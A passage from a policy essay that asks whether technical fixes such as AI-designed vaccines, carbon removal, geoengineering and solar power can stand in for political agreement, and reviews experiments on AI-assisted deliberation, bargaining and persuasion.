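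Comparing places can't show that politics caused the difference, because Trump's voters also tend to be older and more rural. Timing provides some evidence. *Vaccination, politics and COVID-19 impacts* sorted counties into five groups by Trump's share of the vote, from under 25% to at least 75%, and compared them on three dates. In May 2020, before there was a vaccine, cases and deaths were much more common where Trump's share was low, because the virus had hit the big cities first. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, which follows individuals instead of counties, finds that political views became a consistent predictor of death only after 2020. It also cites earlier research in which Republicans died of Covid at higher rates than Democrats, especially once vaccines were available.

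A faster design tool would not have made people more willing to be vaccinated, though a better one might have if it had produced a vaccine with milder side effects. But Americans of both parties had access to the same vaccines, so the product can't explain why they chose differently. Anyone estimating the adoption term for a future vaccine needs to forecast public trust, which might be lower next time.

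### After the emergency

On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was ending 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines don't protect well enough against respiratory infections like Covid and flu. The US government, which had funded the gamble on Covid vaccines in 2020, was withdrawing from the technology best suited to rapid design. An AI that could design an mRNA vaccine in an hour would not have saved a project that had lost its funding, though one that designed a much more protective vaccine would at least have answered Kennedy's stated objection.

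If one government withdraws, companies and other countries can continue the research, which is the main strength of a best-shot problem. But the withdrawal makes the next vaccine less likely to be ready on time, so a forecast based only on the generous spending of 2020 would be too optimistic.

Governments have also been negotiating over how to share the next vaccine. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement (WHO). Countries can't sign it yet because they haven't finished an annex on sharing samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, together with the benefits that come from them (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*).

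Rich countries want rapid access to samples and data and have resisted enforceable standard contracts for the companies that use them. After what happened in 2021, poorer countries understandably fear that they would hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines (Hindustan Times, *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*). In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks by a year. In July the African countries and the European Union each proposed a system with binding contracts, but the two proposals differ fundamentally on how to handle sequence data and when companies would owe something in return, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). The September round ended without consensus, although delegates saw their positions moving closer (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). On 13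 November the member states again promised to finish, this time by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

Better AI could make this dispute harder to settle. As companies become able to do more with a sequence alone, they have less need for physical samples. A sequence is much easier to copy and harder to trace than a sample, so poorer countries would have more reason to demand a contract before releasing a sequence. AI also needs the data, and if the country where the next outbreak began kept the pathogen's sequence secret for a month, that delay would be fifteen times as long as the whole design stage in 2020.

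The first human trial of a vaccine whose active ingredient was designed entirely by AI also depended on shared data. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax trained a machine-learning system on sequences that surveillance programmes around the world had collected from the coronavirus family that includes SARS and Covid-19. The system designed a single ingredient meant to protect against the whole family, including viruses that have not yet spread to people.

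Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials* reports that 39 healthy volunteers received the vaccine and that it raised no safety concerns. Their antibodies against two Covid variants rose slightly, and the effect on the original Covid strain and on SARS was limited. Geo News' *In a first, 'universal vaccine' designed by AI* (2026) quotes the published paper as saying that the data do "not support a robust vaccine-induced increase" over the antibodies people already had. This was a hard test because all the volunteers had already had two or three Covid vaccinations and many people were catching the virus at the time. First trials are meant to check safety and can't settle whether a vaccine works.

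The trial ran from late 2021 to 2023 and the results appeared in 2026, so they are weak evidence of what today's AI could design. The trial is better evidence of how long it takes to develop a vaccine, since the company dates from 2017 and was still planning its second trial in mid-2026 (BioSpace's *AI-Designed Universal Coronavirus Vaccine Clears First Human Trial*).

A vaccine of this kind could still save far more time than a faster response to an outbreak. If it worked, scientists could complete the trials before an outbreak, so most of the 332 days would not be needed once one began. But somebody would have to pay for those trials, and for factories or a stockpile, while no outbreak was worrying voters.

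### Success without much agreement

There was no pandemic agreement in 2020, but a few companies still invented Covid vaccines, and a few governments paid for most of the work and bought most of the early doses. China and Russia exported their vaccines to countries that were still waiting. If Watson and colleagues are even roughly right, millions of people are alive because the technical route didn't require the whole world to agree first. Critics of the necessity argument should accept this as good evidence for it, at least where each country can protect its own people.

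The eradication of smallpox shows that a weakest-link problem can also be solved, even by enemies. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, and WHO intensified it in 1967 under an American director. The Soviet Union donated huge amounts of vaccine, and the United States provided money and experts. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, during the Cold War.

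Unlike disarmament, eradicating smallpox didn't require either superpower to give up an advantage, and each could stop vaccinating its own people once the disease was gone. Smallpox was also unusually well suited to eradication because it had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to spot, and one vaccination protected people for years. Health workers didn't need to vaccinate everyone, since they could find each case and vaccinate the people around it.

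Technology also helped. A freeze-dried vaccine survived the heat, and a simple forked needle used less of it and took little training. But doctors had known how to vaccinate against smallpox since 1796, 184 years before the disease was declared eradicated. Smallpox is still the only human disease to have been eradicated, and the campaign against polio, which began in 1988, hasn't finished. These cases suggest that governments sometimes cooperate and that a good vaccine is not enough on its own.

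### Screening DNA orders and repairing software

Screening orders for custom-made DNA is another defence whose effect depends on who adopts it. Laboratories can order this DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone trying to build a dangerous virus might do the same. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but screening costs money and can drive away customers, and a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

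If 45 of 50 suppliers screen orders, a buyer who knows which five don't can order from one of them, so 90% participation gives no protection against him. A buyer who doesn't know, and tries suppliers at random, will get seven or eight refusals on average before one fills the order. Those refusals may not stop him if they stay private, but if suppliers report each one to the police, the police have several chances to catch him. Screening by most suppliers can therefore help a good deal, but only if there is a rule about reporting and somebody acts on the reports.

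AI could make screening cheaper, which might persuade more suppliers to adopt it. It could also recognise a dangerous gene that someone had rewritten to look harmless, though AI may have made the rewriting possible. Unlike AI, a law could force an unwilling supplier to screen.

Software repairs depend on fewer people. When a program's maintainers fix a flaw, each user who installs the repair gains some protection, whether or not anyone else installs it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives about 50 partners access to its Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source programs, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and reports what it finds.

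By May, Claude Mythos had found 6,202 apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and judged about nine in ten to be real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

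The gap has since grown. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings of all kinds and 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, an increase of nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

That makes a fix rate of about 0.6%, which understates adoption. Maintainers can't fix a flaw before they hear of it, and in September Anthropic's records listed only about 2,100 findings as reported to maintainers and awaiting a fix. The November total also includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public count leaves out any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products without announcing it.

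Some of those who use the AI on their own software have fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than all the fixes in Anthropic's public count. Business customers of another Anthropic tool, which also proposes repairs, patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks (HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*). Unlike a volunteer who receives many reports from a stranger, Mozilla and these businesses chose to look for flaws and can pay engineers to deal with the results.

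Users also have to act, and publishing a repair can put those who delay in more danger, because attackers can study the repair to find the flaw.

AI may be able to do more of this work than it can with vaccines, because it can write and test a software repair within hours, while a vaccine trial has to wait for people to fall ill. Maintainers would still have to decide whether to trust the new code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have had reason to be careful, since they concluded that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner didn't describe vulnerabilities.

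## Climate policy: promised technology in models and experiments

Companies had working Covid vaccines less than a year after scientists identified the virus. Governments trying to limit climate change have relied for much longer on technologies that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. Their plans show what can go wrong when people assume that a technology will work and be adopted. Climate policy has also given optimists about technology their best example, solar power.

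### How carbon removal entered the models

Governments learn how to limit warming partly from integrated assessment models, computer programs that simulate the economy, energy, land use and the climate together. A modeller chooses a goal, such as keeping warming below 2°C, and the program calculates the most cost-effective way to reach it, according to IIASA, an Austrian research institute that builds such models. The result is a scenario, which describes decade by decade how the world's energy, land use and emissions would change.

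Modellers discount later costs, much as Bostrom discounted later years of life, so a measure counts as cheaper the later it is paid for. If removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air will cost $200 in fifty years, that counts as about $17 today at a discount rate of 5% a year. The program will therefore select it over any emission cut that costs more than $17 a tonne now.

In *The trouble with negative emissions*, the climate scientists Anderson and Peters (2016) blame the large amounts of carbon removal in scenarios on this discounting and on the modellers' usual assumption of perfect knowledge of future technology. This assumption amounts to setting the probabilities of capability and adoption at 1.

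A higher price for removal would not fully account for the risk of failure. If half of all removal plants were expected to break down, planners could order twice as many, and the cost in the example would rise from $17 to $35. But if the whole technology fails, extra plants don't help, and by then it is too late to make the early cuts.

Removal also let modellers meet targets that their models could no longer meet without it. Emissions kept rising while governments discussed stricter limits, and soon almost the only way to meet a limit in a model was to exceed it and take the carbon back out of the air later. Modellers mostly used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which involves growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. According to *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson,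 2020), BECCS was easier to model than other kinds of removal. It also produces energy to sell, which makes it look cheaper.

Anderson and Peters examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. These allowed the world to emit between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 until temperatures peaked, equal to 15 to 30 years of emissions at the rate of the time. In many of them, the amount of carbon dioxide removed from the air was about as large as this allowance. The crops for bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) would typically have covered one to two times the area of India. Many scenarios had BECCS spreading on a large scale as early as 2030, although there was only one large demonstration plant in 2016.

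Ten years later, the world removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). Nearly all of it is removed by forests and other long-established methods. New methods, which include BECCS, machines that filter the air, and charcoal mixed into soil, remove 0.002 billion tonnes. The table compares countries' pledges with scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C and cut emissions very ambitiously.

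| Year | Removal pledged by countries (billion tonnes a year) | Removal in the scenarios | Part of it from new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 2035 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 2050 | 3.6 | 8.75 | 3.5 |

Removal by new methods has been growing by 40% a year. If that continues, it will reach about 11 million tonnes in 2030, less than a sixth of the amount in the scenarios. Even that may be optimistic, since existing projects and those under construction add up to 8 million tonnes, and companies have built only a fifth of the capacity they planned in recent years.

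The figure for 2050 is less far-fetched than it looks. Reaching it from today's level would take growth of about 35% a year for 25 years, which Edwards and colleagues place between the growth rates of solar panels and electric cars, the fastest-growing climate technologies so far. They also find that emission cuts account for at least 80% of the drop to net zero in cost-effective scenarios that fit the Paris Agreement, so modellers aren't proposing carbon removal as a substitute for cuts. But the world can now hardly meet the 1.5°C goal without removal. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* explains that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade, so the world could meet the goal only by bringing temperatures back down.

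### Whether the promise replaced early cuts

Anderson and Peters warned that governments which counted on carbon removal would cut emissions too slowly. If removal worked as well as it does in the models, the world would overshoot its temperature goals slightly and briefly. If it failed, warming would rise towards the 4°C that people had feared before the Paris Agreement, and poor communities with low emissions would suffer most. So they wanted governments to fund research on removal but plan their emission cuts as if it won't work at scale.

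The amounts involved support their caution. If the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year and postpones its cuts by a decade, it adds 400 billion tonnes. Even if no removal were needed for anything else, removing that much would take 46 years at the rate in the 2050 scenarios and 200,000 years at the current rate of the new methods.

McLaren and Markusson argue that this kind of delay has already happened several times. They trace how governments changed the form of their climate targets and which technologies those governments hoped for each time.

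| Period | Form of the target | Promised technology | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1992 | Stable levels of greenhouse gases | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests | Britain's nuclear revival produced one plant |
| Around 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, cleaner fuels, carbon capture at fossil-fuel plants | Some efficiency and fuel switching, but carbon capture hardly got beyond research facilities |
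| Around 2009 | A limit on carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon capture, with BECCS appearing in models | Almost no carbon capture in practice |
| 2011–2012 | A total budget for emissions | Carbon removal, mainly BECCS | Mostly still imaginary |
| From 2015 | A limit on warming | BECCS and other kinds of removal | Still unproven on a large scale in 2020 |

Each technology first appeared as a cheaper way to meet a target and later became indispensable because other measures had fallen behind. The paper doesn't accuse anyone of planning this, and suggests that scientists and modellers often made the promises in good faith. Its clearest example of harm is the "capture-ready" power station. The promise that carbon capture could be added later made it easier for companies to keep building fossil-fuel plants.

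This history doesn't prove that the promises caused the delay. A government unwilling to cut emissions might have done just as little without the promise of carbon capture, and McLaren and Markusson describe politics and promises as shaping each other. They also attribute the stalling of carbon capture to other causes, including high costs, public opposition and the 2008 financial crisis. Most of their national examples come from Britain. They don't assess solar power as a separate promise, which makes the record of technology look worse than it was.

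Modellers can reply that a scenario shows what would have to happen for the world to meet a target and isn't a forecast. If almost every path to 1.5°C includes carbon removal, they ought to say so. Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), who work with such models, warn in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* that what is feasible in a model may not be feasible in the real world, and the other way round.

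That is a good answer to the charge that modellers made false predictions. But Anderson and Peters complained instead that policymakers and even many academics didn't realise how much removal the scenarios contained. A modeller can fairly say that we can stay below 2°C if removal works. This becomes asymmetric realism when a minister assumes that removal will work and plans accordingly.

Other scientists wrote to *Science* in defence of removal, comparing it to a life preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it may not save them. According to Geoengineering Monitor, Anderson and Peters replied that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent because we might be able to save them with a technology we hadn't yet developed. The life preserver comparison seems right for carbon dioxide already in the air, since it's too late to prevent those emissions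 and any means of removing them is welcome, but the torrent comparison seems right for emissions that governments can still decide to prevent.

### Are fast cuts any more realistic?

The critics of removal want rapid cuts instead, and the symmetry requirement applies to those too. To assess how feasible such cuts are, Brutschin and colleagues chose 24 indicators, such as the growth of solar power, the price of carbon and the number of coal plants that would have to close early. For each, they used past experience and earlier research to decide how much change in a decade should cause low, medium or high concern. They then applied these thresholds to scenarios from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body.

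In the 1.5°C scenarios, institutions caused much more concern than technology. A region was rated a high concern if it scored below 0.6 for quality of government but had to cut emissions per person by more than 20% in a decade. Rich countries mostly did well. In many scenarios, governments in Asia, in Russia and its neighbours, and in the Middle East and Africa cut emissions faster than their capacity seemed to allow.

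So the models' assumptions about both politics and technology were too optimistic. A critic can't take carbon removal out of a scenario, keep the rapid emissions cuts and call the result realistic. But delaying the cuts by ten years significantly increased the overall level of concern. Scenarios with early action were more disruptive at first but raised fewer concerns later in the century.

The finding on institutions rests on only one indicator, compared with eight for technology. The technology indicators also assume ideal conditions for growth and ignore public opposition, which makes the technical route look more feasible than it is. Brutschin and colleagues stress that they are mapping difficulties, not ruling out any scenario. Governments can also become more capable, and the study's data on future governance assume that in many regions they will.

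### Geoengineering as the lesser evil

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, revived interest in the idea in 2006. He thought cutting emissions was by far the better solution but called the hope that it would happen "a pious wish".

In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, the philosopher Gardiner (2010) reconstructs the case for geoengineering research, which is the necessity argument with geoengineering in place of AI. The argument is that governments are failing to cut emissions and will probably keep failing, so people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be less bad, but people will have that choice only if scientists start serious research now.

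Gardiner mainly doubts the people who would carry out geoengineering. In his view, climate policy fails largely because the people who benefit from burning fuel can pass the harm on to poorer countries and later generations. This gives them a motive to accept weak arguments that excuse them, which he calls moral corruption. The same people would decide what to do about geoengineering. They might pay for some research, which is cheap, and feel they had done their duty to future generations, while leaving others to live with the risks. According to notes on his shorter piece, *Is Geoengineering the “Lesser Evil”?*, Gardiner concludes that the proposal is as likely to encourage political inertia as to cure it.

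Gardiner also argues that someone who recommends only geoengineering research is assuming that emission cuts, clean energy and help for climate refugees all have no realistic chance. If politics is that bad, he says, it isn't clear why a research programme would fare better. There are also other ways to prepare for an emergency, such as stockpiling solar panels or starting a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap.

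Supporters of geoengineering can answer that research costs little and that one country could do the spraying by itself, for far less than the cost of replacing the world's energy system. By the test for unequal verdicts, that is a legitimate reason to be more optimistic about geoengineering.

Starting to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere is a best-shot problem, meaning that one capable actor is enough, and there is reason to expect that somebody will start. But the spraying would also have to continue, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If emissions continue and the spraying then stops, the warming that the particles masked returns quickly, and Gardiner notes that this could be worse than never having sprayed at all. The programme would therefore have to survive every war and change of government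 for decades or longer, and every state capable of stopping it would have to leave it alone. If there were a 1% chance each year of something stopping it, the chance of it running unbroken for a century would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If one country can cool the climate alone by spraying aerosols, the decision to start is easier, but the politics afterwards are more dangerous. Cooling would affect regions differently, and Gardiner doubts that major powers would stand aside while one of them changed the climate for everyone. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* adds that researchers usually imagine someone spraying for the good of the climate, whereas real states might do it for military or commercial advantage, or to compete with each other. A country whose harvest failed could blame whoever had sprayed, whether or not the spraying was the cause.

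In *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, Clark traces the dispute to different expectations of politics. Research on solar geoengineering looks like a feasible way to limit the damage if the shift to clean energy is going to be too slow to prevent catastrophe, but like a distraction if a fast and reasonably fair shift is still possible. Settling the dispute therefore requires an estimate of how fast governments could act, and their slowness so far is only part of the evidence. When Crutzen wrote in 2006, global emissions had risen by almost 30% since 1990 and solar power was still expensive.

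### Does the promise of a fix weaken support for cuts?

Gardiner worries, as do Anderson and Peters, that people who hear of a technical fix will lose interest in cutting emissions. Researchers could test part of this by telling a randomly chosen half of a group about carbon removal or geoengineering, then asking everyone how strongly they support a carbon tax. Those who were told might feel relieved and support the tax less. They might also conclude that climate change must be very serious if scientists are considering spraying particles into the atmosphere, and support it more.

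A small experiment could easily miss an effect that matters. Suppose 60% of people support the tax, and hearing about the fix lowers this to 57%, a three-point drop that could decide a close referendum. With 500 people in each half, the experiment would have only about a one in six chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 4,200 people in each half. Finding no effect among a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence that promises do no harm. The answers might also depend on which fix people heard about, since planting trees sounds much less alarming than dimming the sun.

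Even a large experiment would measure only voters' first reactions to a few paragraphs of text, whereas governments hear about a technology over many years, often from companies that would profit from delay. A government can also write future carbon removal into its plans without any voter changing their mind or even noticing.

In *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner recalls that Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, wrote an article in 2008 presenting a cheap technical fix as a reason to ease off on emission cuts. Congress was then debating a climate bill that ultimately failed. Wagner adds that this is just what one would expect Gingrich to say. The article is direct evidence that politicians use the promise of a fix to argue against cuts, but it doesn't show that the promise changed anyone's vote, including Gingrich's.

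### Solar power without a global cap

The world has never had a binding limit on its total emissions, and under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own pledge. Solar power still became cheap and spread. According to Edwards and colleagues, the world's solar capacity grew more than 500-fold between 2004 and 2024, or by about 37% a year. Someone who correctly predicted in 2004 that countries would never agree on a cap would have been wrong to conclude that clean energy would therefore stay marginal.

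Solar panels do well on the test for unequal verdicts. A panel gives its owner electricity whatever the neighbours do, so cheap panels need no treaty or public spirit. This fits Weinberg's hope for a fix that takes people as they are. Panels are also small, and Brutschin and colleagues expect technologies that come in many small units to spread faster than those that need huge plants. They rate concern as high if solar power's share of electricity rises by more than 20 percentage points in a decade, while their threshold for BECCS is 5 points.

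Panels had to become cheap first, however, and governments did much to lower their price. Engineers built the first practical solar cell in 1954, but for decades solar cells were too expensive for most uses on Earth. Governments paid for research. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed panel owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years. Britain required electricity companies to buy some of their power from renewable sources. Chinese manufacturers, with support from their government, then built enormous factories to supply the growing market.

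These policies worked because manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them. Suppose the price falls by 20% each time total production doubles. A 500-fold increase in production takes about nine doublings, which cuts the price to 0.8^9, or about 13%, of its starting level. German electricity customers paid a good part of the high early prices, and people all over the world can now buy cheap panels as a result.

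Solar power is evidence for both technology and politics. It shows that a few willing governments can make a technology cheap enough for reluctant ones to adopt, which greatly weakens the claim that nothing can happen until everybody agrees. A defender of AI can fairly hope that AI will do the same for batteries or fusion. But solar panels became cheap without advanced AI, so the example doesn't support the premise that no less risky remedy is available.

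Cheap solar panels haven't solved climate change either. They produce nothing at night, so countries need storage, power lines and permission to build both. They don't directly replace the fuel in ships or the coal in steelmaking. New clean power doesn't close existing coal plants. When Brutschin and colleagues wrote, the average coal plant in China and India was only about eleven or twelve years old, and the owners will want to run these plants for decades more.

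*Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (Dotson, 2026) treats such obstacles as evidence against bets like Schmidt's. Dotson, an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the same point about existing technology as the Project Syndicate commentary, and blames fossil-fuel companies and a lack of political will. AI may even add to the problem. Dotson cites a projection that data centres could use nearly 13% of American electricity by 2028, and his organisation's analysis found that natural gas would supply most of the growth under current policies. With better policies, wind and solar could supply most of it.

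He makes more generous assumptions about politics. He writes that the clean energy transition could go as well as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme "if only the commitment were there", but that commitment is what people disagree about. Those were also projects that one government could carry out alone. His other example, the international effort to repair the ozone layer, is closer to what climate policy requires.

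Solar power is a poor guide to carbon removal, even though the new removal methods are growing about as fast. A solar panel produces electricity that its owner wants. Some removal methods have useful by-products, such as better soil, but burying carbon dioxide mostly benefits everyone else, so it happens only if somebody pays. Edwards and colleagues report that Microsoft bought 82% of the credits for new kinds of removal and has recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. At $200 a tonne, the 3.5 billion tonnes that new methods remove in the 2050 scenarios would cost $700 billion a year. If AI halved the price, governments would still have to pay $350 billion a year or force polluters to pay it.

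## Experiments: can AI make political agreement easier?

Defenders of AI can accept that its inventions depend on political support and reply that AI might also make that support more likely, for example by helping governments reach agreements they now fail to reach.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for speeding up particular AI applications, including tools that help rivals cooperate. It isn't arguing for a general race to build AI, and it calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today. An automated negotiator could consider far more deals than diplomats have time for, and could use secrets that neither side would show the other. Other systems could check treaties and perhaps enforce parts of them. Bostrom goes further and suggests superintelligence itself could help the world avoid war.

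### Two reasons rivals fail to agree

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so it is odd that governments ever choose it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that rational governments miss a deal they would both prefer for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength and determination and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to credibly promise to keep the deal.

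Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim territory worth 100. A war would cost each of them 10, and North would win it with probability 0.6. North can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and South 40 − 10 = 30, so any division that gives North between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

Now suppose South doesn't know about North's new missiles and puts North's chance of winning at 0.3. South expects 60 from a war and North still expects 50, so no division of 100 gives both of them that much. North could announce the missiles, but it would have a motive to announce them even if they didn't exist, and displaying them might help South defend itself. If an AI system that both sides trusted inspected the missiles and told South only that North's chance was about 0.6, a deal would be possible again.

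The other obstacle can remain even when both sides know everything. Suppose North is growing stronger and by next year would win a war with a probability of 0.9. North would then expect 80 from fighting, so South could hope for 20 at most, whereas it can expect 30 by attacking now. North would promise South a permanent share of 35 to avoid a war today, because the remaining 65 is better than the 50 it expects from fighting now. But next year North could expect 80 from fighting and would have no reason to keep its promise. South can foresee this, so it attacks, even if a mediator has explained the whole problem to both governments.

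*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a race to superintelligence involves both obstacles, especially the second. A country close to building superintelligence might soon be so strong that no promise it made today would reassure its rivals, and they might attack first. This argument is theoretical, but it means the technology that is supposed to help governments make peace could also give them a reason to fight.

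### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI and agreement is about opinions and didn't involve any threats or promises. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. It works in this way:

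1. Each member of a group of about five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election, and shows the group the most successful drafts.
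4. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements in the same way, the members rank those too, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Across the experiments, 5,734 people took part, and they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, rating them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

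People often changed their views during the process, and groups ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of people chosen to represent the British population. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) puts the assembly's size at about 200. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), the assembly discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, without the fact-finding and expert testimony of a real assembly.

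*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment can't show whether people reasoned their way to agreement or whether the machine found wording that nobody minded. Diplomats can already produce such wording, as Trump and Xi's agreement about guardrails for AI suggests.

Later, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* reused the assembly's data to compare ways of selecting opinions, but it didn't test the mediator again. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and writing take up so much of the participants' time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, cites promising early evidence from 2025 that a similar tool can improve the notes that users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts. That application is closer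 to everyday use, but still very different from negotiating a treaty.

The follow-up also suggests how a mediator could handle a thousand people. They would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. This might help Hume's thousand neighbours work out a plan, but it wouldn't stop any of them from leaving the expense to the others. Nobody in the virtual assembly had to pay for what the group statement recommended.

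Sometimes, however, most of the difficulty is in working out a plan. Tessler and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and other members of the public helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took twenty years. A machine that collected opinions and drafted compromises might have saved much of that time.

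Tessler and colleagues regard negotiations between countries as a more speculative use. The governments would first have to agree to use the AI, and they might still leave the details of high-stakes agreements to ordinary diplomacy. The machine also relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and the researchers don't know whether participants would act in good faith if real political interests were at stake. In 1962 a government willing to accept ten inspections would have had good reason to tell a mediator that it could accept only three. A mediator that relies on what governments choose to tell it doesn't remove this problem, which is Fearon's first obstacle.

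### Bargaining with an AI's help

Some experiments do give people a reason to hide what they want. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew only their own values for the chips. Players took turns proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or decline, and the game ended after nine turns.

Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same AI. An "advisor" suggested moves, a "coach" commented on the player's own idea before the player acted on it, and a "delegate" made the move itself. The advisor was the favorite of 44% of players, and the delegate of 19%. But only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. The AI's proposals created more value than the players' own proposals in all three games, but people who had an advisor or coach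 often changed its suggestions or ignored them. Gains also rose by 21.6% for players who weren't using the delegate, because it offered them better trades.

The AI therefore helped most when people gave up control, which they were reluctant to do. A government would probably be even more reluctant. If it did let an AI negotiate a treaty, its parliament would still have to approve the result and could change or reject it, much as the players did with the advisor's suggestions.

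The game also leaves out Fearon's second obstacle. Each swap took effect at once, so no player had to trust another to keep a promise next year.

The stakes in these experiments were small. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), an earlier study that also used a chip-trading game, 216 people received $4 plus whatever they gained in one of their two games. *PieArena* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, included business students with a full semester of negotiation training, who played for course credit and a chance to win $200. *PieArena* defends these incentives by citing a review of 74 experiments, which found that payment size made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. That is a fair defence of the experiments as studies of how people bargain. But paying a student more doesn't expose her to the risks a minister faces, who could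 lose office over a concession and whose rivals could spend years using anything she reveals.

### Persuasion can help either side

Even when governments reach an agreement, voters or a parliament may reject it. AI might help to win them over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people.

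In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points more than the control conversation, and every group of human persuaders moved it much less.

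| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters competed under favourable conditions. They chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours on full pay and could win £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

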